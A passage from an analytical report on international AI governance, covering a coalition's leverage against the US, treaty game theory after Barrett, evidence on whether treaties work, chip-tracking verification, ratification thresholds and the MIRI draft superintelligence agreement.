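### How much pressure could the coalition apply?

The coalition has only a small share of the world's computing power, but it has other sources of leverage. Its members include many rich customers, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over their export. Dutch leaders would also risk a great deal by using the company to put pressure on the United States, their main ally.

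#### American retaliation

The United States does not appear to have threatened the signatories of either call, perhaps because neither text has cost an American company anything. A binding condition on sales would be more likely to draw threats. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Two months earlier, he had broken off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada, which has signed both calls, dropped the tax within days.

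Supporters can reply that a joint rule is harder to punish. Trump could pressure Canada alone, but tariffs on more than thirty countries at once would also raise prices for Americans. Some of the companies may not want his protection, either. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the UN Security Council in September that they favoured common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, and one shared test would be cheaper for them than thirty national ones. This is the supporters' best argument, but it holds only if the test is one the companies would accept anyway. OpenAI's support might not extend to a rule that made it delay a profitable model.

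#### Dependence on American and Chinese models

The coalition's members would suffer too if a developer stayed away. Their hospitals, banks and programmers increasingly rely on American models, and the June cutoff showed that a single US government order could end access to the newest ones overnight. A government that blocked a model for failing a safety test would similarly cut off its own citizens. Some users would turn to open Chinese models, which are harder to block.

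European leaders want to reduce this dependence by building more of their own technology. On 2 December, eight large European companies agreed to cooperate on AI projects, including computing capacity from ASML and the French developer Mistral. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) quotes Macron as saying he was convinced that Europe could win the race. Stubb, von der Leyen and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who had all signed the Nordic call, were with him.

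Asking for control of frontier AI conflicts somewhat with trying to catch up with it. Good European models would make a threat to exclude American ones more believable, since customers would have alternatives. But European governments might become reluctant to accept rules that slowed their own companies. The same could happen in Canada, which announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before the company and the government both signed the Paris Call.

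#### Different national interests

The members also want different things. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders, but when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, his AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and research funding. Kenya and South Africa have reason to care about the part of the Nordic call on access to expertise. The United Arab Emirates depends on American chips for its data centres, and its Technology Innovation Institute did not keep its Seoul pledge.

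A coalition can accommodate these differences if it starts with a narrow agreement. Common definitions and shared test results would suit nearly all of these governments, and they could add conditions on sales later, starting in the countries most willing to enforce them. But the EU would probably do most of the enforcing for a long time, so companies might see the system as European regulation that other countries had merely signed.

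### Britain's G20 presidency in 2027

Britain was not among the first signatories of either call, but its G20 presidency in 2027 may give it the best opportunity to bring the calls' ideas to the countries that stayed out. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would make AI central to the presidency, and at the Paris meeting he offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

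Some of the technical work has begun. Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in autumn 2026. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), the two governments will develop compatible security standards, look for areas where common international standards could follow, and share sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They may also run coordinated evaluations and exchange staff.

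In 2009 G20 leaders asked the FATF, a standards body, for a public list of high-risk countries, and the FATF published one the following February. Burnham could ask the G20 for a similar mandate on AI, perhaps starting with a common test of whether models help hackers, since every member has banks and power grids to protect.

The G20 works by consensus, and the United States has asked it not to govern AI. If the United States refused to agree to a standard, Britain could still circulate a draft and invite willing members to adopt it, but it would have to decide whether to join the coalition itself. Burnham has promised to advance international standards and to encourage AI's use in medicine and other fields. He has not said whether Britain would keep out a model that failed to meet those standards.

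## What makes states accept and keep binding rules

A coalition that set conditions on AI sales would have to persuade governments to join and then keep them from leaving under American pressure. The economist Scott Barrett studied the same problem for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), starting from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty. An injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but the Court cannot force the offender to accept a punishment, according to an account of Barrett's model by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

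### A treaty among ten equal states

Suppose ten identical states are developing a risky kind of AI, and each can choose to hold back. A state that holds back loses 4 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *k* states join a treaty and hold back, each member gets *k* − 4 and each outsider gets *k*.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
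| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

No state would restrain itself alone, because it would give up 4 to gain 1. A group of four would only break even, so five is the smallest group that gains.

Now suppose the treaty lapses if membership falls below five. If one of five members left, the treaty would end and that state's payoff would fall from 1 to 0, so it stays. The threat to let the treaty lapse is believable because the other four would gain nothing by continuing. Outsiders don't join either, since each gets 5 outside the treaty and would get 2 as a sixth member.

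A treaty of all ten would be worth twice as much in total, but it isn't stable. Each member gets 6, while a state that left would get 9 as long as the other nine kept their promises. Agreeing that the treaty lapses if anyone leaves wouldn't solve this. The remaining nine would still get 5 each by carrying on, so a government thinking of leaving could expect them to do that rather than end the treaty and lose out. Barrett also modelled repeated dealings in which states must still be willing to carry out a punishment when the time comes, and the results were no more encouraging.

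Even the treaty of five may be hard to start, because every state would rather stay outside it. The FAO notes that starting is easier when countries differ, since those with the most to gain can be expected to go first.

In the FAO's ten-country example, members cut pollution further as others join, but the stable treaty has only three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives the same maximum of three for a standard version of the model. Some versions produce large treaties, but mainly when full cooperation would add very little.

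### Making it costly to stay out

The simplest remedy is to penalize states outside the treaty. If every outsider loses 4, a state that leaves the treaty of ten gets 9 − 4 = 5, less than the 6 it had as a member. Any penalty above 3 would be enough.

The hard part, though, is recruiting enough members to impose the penalty, which a small group may not be able to do. Suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, and each restriction lowers an outsider's payoff by half a point. An outsider facing five members gets 2.5 points and would get only 2 by joining, so it stays out. Facing seven members, it gets 3.5 points outside and 4 inside, so it joins, and the remaining states follow. Rhode Island was in much the same position as this last outsider once nine American states had ratified the Constitution.

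The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with non-members, according to *Earth stewardship*. The economist William Nordhaus has suggested a similar approach to climate change, in which only participating countries would receive trade benefits. Proposals to make market access depend on AI safety tests would work the same way. But trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, and restricting trade with the United States would badly hurt most countries that did it.

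### When two of the ten are indispensable

Two states lead in AI, so the ten states in the example can no longer be treated as interchangeable. Suppose restraint benefits no one unless both leaders take part. A treaty among the other eight, which would have given each member 4 under the earlier assumption, now gives each −4, because each bears the burden of restraint and gets no benefit. Adding one leader doesn't help if the other stays out.

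Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, rely on a similar assumption in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they would probably have a couple of years before another country overtook them.

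In the example, the two leaders have a reason to stay because they are indispensable. If one of them left the treaty of ten, the others would have no reason to continue, and the leader would get 0 instead of the 9 an ordinary state could hope for by leaving. But this only works if the treaty was worth joining, and a leader probably gives up more than other states do. If each leader gives up 12 through restraint, it gets 10 − 12 = −2 even when everyone joins. The other eight could solve this by transferring 1 each, which would give each leader 4 and leave it with 2. In practice, these transfers might be minerals, chips or trade concessions, and each leader would also have to believe that its rival was not getting the better deal.

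### Universal talks, a small group or a framework convention

Talks that include every state suit rules that place little burden on each one, such as incident reporting. They are less suited to a limit that burdens states heavily, because staying out becomes more attractive with each state that joins. Negotiators who need everyone's agreement are also likely to weaken the text.

A small group can accept stricter duties as long as it includes both leaders. But in the original example, the two leaders alone would each get −2. They would need three more members before anyone gained, perhaps countries that make chips or have serious AI developers of their own.

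A framework convention postpones the choice by starting with light duties and adding stricter ones through protocols. Harstad finds that a modest agreement sometimes does better than a strict one because it attracts more countries. This is a good argument for climate policy, where every country's emissions count, but a hundred extra members may add almost nothing to limits on frontier AI if neither of the two leading countries joins. A framework could still give those members a place to prepare, but they would be unwise to restrain their own developers before the leading countries joined.

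### What treaties have achieved

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. The researchers found these studies by searching 24,096 records, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. One of the researchers, Mathieu Poirier, told Nautilus that the review covered 53 treaties.

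The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which compares an estimated effect with its statistical uncertainty. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect overall.

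The researchers also compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. The protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the researchers planned in advance to compare enforcement mechanisms, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance result afterwards.

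Two weaker findings are relevant to how governments negotiate. Treaties from larger forums tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators diluted them to accommodate more countries. Studies also found larger effects immediately after signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiation itself may change how governments behave.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed rebuttal of the review, but there are reasons to be cautious about its findings. A Z-statistic reflects the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a small effect can have a large Z-statistic if the study is large. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that there is too little research on many treaties to know whether they work. The effect of a security treaty is particularly hard to measure when its main benefit is that a war didn't happen.

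The finding on enforcement also needs careful interpretation, because a treaty can have an enforcement clause that fails to deter violations. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* gives the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's members can recommend collective measures or refer a serious case to the Security Council, but neither power seemed very effective when the Assad government used gas in Syria.

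### States choose treaties they can keep

Most governments comply with most of their treaties, but this may be because the treaties require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate this problem with an analogy in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A school board member compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the one that rehearses less may have chosen easier music.

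Governments often sign treaties that require roughly what they would have done anyway. Because of this selection problem, judging what a treaty has changed requires estimating how its members would have behaved without it. The American and Chinese promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, for example, looks like something both countries would have done anyway.

Downs and colleagues also show why harder treaties need more enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for a set number of periods. Two periods are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating if the cut is more than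 about 37%. A government's good record on AI declarations would therefore be poor evidence that it would keep to a limit on training.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) accepts that the selection problem is real but argues that a treaty can both attract states that are willing to comply and constrain them afterwards. For instance, a government might sign because it already intended to comply, and its successor might then find the promise awkward to break. The European withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that this effect is limited when a government thinks its security is at risk.

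Selection may also distort the finding on enforcement. Governments presumably accept penalties more readily when they don't expect to incur them, so some treaties with strong enforcement may do well because their members were already willing to comply.

### Verification

Getting a state to comply with an agreement can be harder than getting it to join. Harstad's reasons are that a state decides every day whether to comply, and that a state that cheats can expect the others to keep their promises until they notice.

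The ten-state example shows how slow inspection can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose all ten states have joined, the payoffs arrive every year, and everyone gives up restraint as soon as they catch a cheat. A government that looks four years ahead gets 6 a year by complying, or 24 in total. If it cheats, it gets 9 a year until the others catch it and nothing after that, so it ends up with 9 if they take one year and 27 if they take three. A government that looks ten years ahead would comply even if they took three years, because it would get 60 by complying.

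Inspection deters cheating when somebody will act on what the inspectors find, which may partly explain why transparency by itself did so little in Hoffman and colleagues' review. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade, where partners can respond to cheating by withdrawing their own concessions, with human rights, where a country gains nothing by mistreating its citizens because another country does. AI limits would be closer to trade, because a country that caught its rival cheating could start training larger models itself. That threat would deter cheating, but carrying it out would also end the treaty.

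The MIRI draft relies mainly on tracking AI chips. It would require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. At first they would need continuing physical access, though the researchers hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later allow fewer inspections.

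Research is harder to monitor. The draft restricts work on more efficient training methods because a better method could make a small, undeclared cluster dangerous. MIRI's *Summary* describes protected channels for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. These might expose a large secret programme, but they would be much less likely to detect a few researchers developing a better method.

### Entry-into-force thresholds that require particular states

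The eight less powerful states in the example can avoid taking on burdens for no benefit by making the treaty take effect only when both leaders have ratified it. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, by contrast, requires ratification by three of the Council's own members, and no Council member leads in frontier AI.

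When a treaty can enter into force only after every state on a named list ratifies it, each of those states has a veto. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear reactors, and it has never entered into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

Negotiators can also require ratification by states that account for a set share of the problem, instead of naming the states that must ratify. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States refused to ratify, but Russia's ratification was enough to bring the protocol into force in 2005.

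An AI treaty could count computing power in the same way. The UN panel puts the United States' share at roughly 75% and China's at roughly 15%. A threshold above 85% would therefore require both countries, while a threshold of 60% would require only the United States. The shares will change, so the treaty would need a fixed date for measuring them.

Either kind of threshold could apply to only part of the treaty. Duties to report incidents might begin after ten ratifications, while limits on training would begin only after the United States and China had ratified. The test-ban treaty is a partial precedent. Its preparatory commission built a monitoring network that has detected North Korean nuclear tests, although the treaty is still not in force.

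### Updating the rules

The MIRI draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic calculations used to train a model. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². A fixed limit would gradually become too loose, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of calculations.

The draft would let a technical body revise the limits. Its director-general could also change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. The United States and China could each veto revisions, and both would have to approve any fundamental amendment. Revising limits this way is much quicker than asking every member to ratify a new one, but either country could block a stricter limit just when that country was about to exceed the old one.

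Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten the reduction schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member. The leading AI states would probably refuse to be outvoted on rules for their own laboratories, but they might agree in advance on a range within which experts could adjust a limit without asking them.

Harstad shows that frequent renegotiation of climate treaties can discourage countries from investing in clean energy, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply will face pressure to accept a tighter limit in the next talks. A government expecting new AI talks might similarly build more data centres first, so that it could bargain for a higher limit. A treaty that lasts longer reduces this problem, but negotiators then have to choose rules for technology that does not exist yet.

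Harstad finds that short treaties can still help build a larger coalition. If the members will sign only a short, less productive treaty while important states are missing, those states gain less by staying out.

### Three legal approaches to an AI treaty

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings about the dangers of AI demand urgent international legal efforts. Their case for urgency is good, given how long treaties usually take. The main objection is that an alarming warning doesn't make a rival trustworthy. In the month the article appeared, Washington and Beijing were each dismissing such warnings as the other's trick.

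Villalobos and Maas focus more on the form of the treaty. They complain that many proposals for AI institutions copy existing bodies based on loose analogies and neglect treaty design. They also criticise a piecemeal approach, in which unconnected treaties cover isolated problems.

The hybrid framework convention they prefer, with firm duties wherever states already agree, would be stronger than an ordinary one, but the selection problem still applies. States are most likely to agree already on duties that demand little of them, so the convention could begin with those and never get to limits on frontier development. Those limits would also need much stronger enforcement than the first duties, and members that joined for the light duties might not want to provide it.

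The MIRI draft begins with the hardest part, an agreement between the United States and China. The two would form an executive council that decides by consensus, and other countries would join later. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any training run above the monitoring threshold. Members could impose sanctions on countries that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

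This design fits the example with two indispensable states better than the other proposals do, but it would also require the most from states. The researchers concede that it would sacrifice some useful AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Other countries might reasonably object to a council that could restrict their research and approve force against them without giving them a vote. The researchers expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every country, with sanctions for those that resist. But a country that joined mainly out of fear would have a strong motive to hide its chips.

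The main objection is that neither government currently wants such an agreement, which the researchers also admit. MIRI therefore suggests working up to it in stages:

1. The two countries promise not to use AI for certain attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs.
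3. They negotiate limits that each side can check, and test the inspection methods together.
4. They turn those limits into a binding agreement and invite other countries to join.

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, although neither country has agreed to give notice of training runs. The third stage would require President Trump to accept the kind of brakes he ruled out that month.
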